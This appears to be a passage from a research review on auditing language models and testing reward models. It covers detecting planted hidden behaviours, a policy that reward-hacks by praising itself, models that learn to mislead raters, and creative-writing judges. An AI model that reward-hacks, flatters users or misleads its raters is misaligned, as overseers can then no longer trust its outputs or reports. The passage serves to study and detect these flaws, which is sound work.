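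An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which has a second model write many text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. That tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents but helped much less with models trained on conversations. Detection rates therefore depend on how the flaws were planted. Automated probing with a standard set of scenarios did worse than conversation overall, but it found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for conversation, so a tester worried about flattery would choose it despite its lower average.

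The tester also has to check that the model has the flaw. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) examined 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Only seven met its requirement that a model show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered model did. Without this check, a tester might blame a method for missing a behaviour that the model hardly showed.

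Planted flaws can also reveal which tests in a set are blind. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions, adding a bonus to the reward for one irrelevant feature at a time. These are the resulting scores on three tests:

| Reward | Instruction following | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
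| No bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Bonus for a set format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The model that learned to praise itself lost almost ten points on instruction following, but beat the cleanly trained model on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges pairs of answers. The researchers suspect that this judge shares some of the planted preferences. In two of the eight settings, the policy never learned to exploit the bonus, probably because it rarely wrote anything that earned the bonus. A reward can therefore be flawed even when training shows no visible exploitation.

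Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity on models that had learned to mislead raters through ordinary RLHF, and it did little better than guessing. A similar method had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. Small samples add further doubt, since a set of tests that caught all 14 planted flaws could still miss up to about 19% of flaws of the same kind, at the 95% confidence level.

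### Judging taste

The quality of creative writing may be a matter of judgment rather than fact, so the tester has to decide whose judgment to use. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, built WritingPreferenceBench to test whether reward models recognize creativity, style and emotional effect when easier clues are removed. They collected stories, poems, advertisements and other texts from 20 language models and removed those with serious language errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. The researchers kept 1,800 pairs of texts, two-thirds in English and the rest in Chinese. In each pair, the texts were similar in length, their scores differed by at least one point, and at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better.

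Four reward models that return only a number averaged 52.7%, barely better than guessing, and 14 language-model judges averaged 53.9%. Three generative reward models, which reason before choosing, averaged about 65% over English and Chinese, and the weakest scored 50% in Chinese. The paper gives 81.8% for generative reward models when it compares them with the other two groups, but that was one model's score in English.

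There are other reasons for caution. Two of the number-only models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres and the same English average, which suggests a copying error. Without those two rows, the group's average is 54.7%. The best model in the group scored 62.6% in English, clearly above chance on 1,200 pairs. The paper also emphasizes swings between genres, such as 18% and 82% on Chinese poetry, but nearly all the scores for that genre are multiples of one-eleventh, so it probably had only about eleven pairs. Length is also loosely controlled, since the lengths of the chosen English texts vary three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

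Generative models haven't outperformed number-only models on every benchmark. On the writing items in *RMGAP*, where the better answer is the one whose style suits the prompt, a leading number-only model scored 67.7% and the generative verifier 62.4%. *RMGAP* measures fit with a stated preference, while the earlier benchmark measures literary merit. On *DeepResearch RewardBench*, which also controls length, language-model judges did better than number-only models.

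A judge that is more accurate on finished texts can still train a worse policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained judges of creative writing, with and without reasoning before the verdict, and used them to train policies. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs but produced worse policies. The policies' styles converged with both kinds of judge. A reader who compares two stories at a time cannot notice that every story has begun to sound alike, so a tester should also have people read many outputs from one policy together.

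### Whether reward models learn more than their labels

The best reason for optimism is that a reward model may learn the quality its labels are meant to track and ignore many of the raters' mistakes. A large language model has already learned a great deal about law, code and arithmetic before it trains on preference pairs. If most labels favour correct answers, it may learn to prefer correct answers more easily than it learns to copy the raters' habits exactly. It might then judge correctly where the raters would not.

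Some evidence suggests that training on easy problems also improves performance on hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), models trained on easy questions recovered 70% to 100% of the benefit of training on hard ones. For example, if a model scored 50% on hard questions without training and 70% after training on hard questions, a score of 66% after training on easy questions would recover 80% of the benefit. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) uses evaluators trained on easier problems as reward models for harder ones. A developer could therefore collect labels only where raters are reliable. In the first study, however, there were signs that the benefit may shrink when the gap in difficulty is large, and the models may have memorized some of the hard questions.

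Learning from unreliable labels is a harder test. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model, the teacher, on human preferences, used it to label new pairs, and trained a larger reward model on those labels. They tested both models on the source dataset and on other datasets about the same broad quality. With Qwen models trained on one harmlessness dataset, the larger model scored 1.48 points higher than its teacher on that dataset but only 0.52 points higher on another. With a different source dataset and training method, the larger model recovered 1,537.5% of the gap between its teacher and a model trained on human labels, yet did slightly worse than its teacher elsewhere. Such a percentage arises when the gap is tiny, as a gain of 1.23 points over a gap of 0.08 points would produce it.

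Keeping the larger model's internal representations close to those it had before training usually helped. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but it too sometimes left the larger model worse than its teacher on a new dataset. All the test labels were preferences from existing datasets, so the study tests transfer from one set of preferences to another, not whether a reward model avoids mistakes that raters everywhere make.

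A few verified answers may be enough to keep reward tied to accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy earned reward when an evaluator answered questions about its work favourably. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept climbing. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. This approach might also work for tasks where experts can check an occasional case, provided those cases resemble the rest.

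To test the optimistic case directly, a developer can have experts relabel a sample of pairs and look separately at those on which the ordinary raters were wrong. Suppose the raters were right on 800 of 1,000 pairs:

| | Correct where raters were right | Correct where raters were wrong | Agreement with raters | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 98% | 10% | 96.4% | 80.4% |
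| Reward model B | 95% | 60% | 84.0% | 88.0% |

Model A has learned to repeat the raters' mistakes, while B has learned to avoid many of them. Yet A would score 12 points higher on an ordinary accuracy test against the raters' labels. Any case for optimism depends on the second column, which requires experts who can tell when the raters were wrong. For a goal that nobody can check, a developer can only fill in that column for a series of increasingly hard tasks that experts can still judge, and see whether B's 60% holds or falls.
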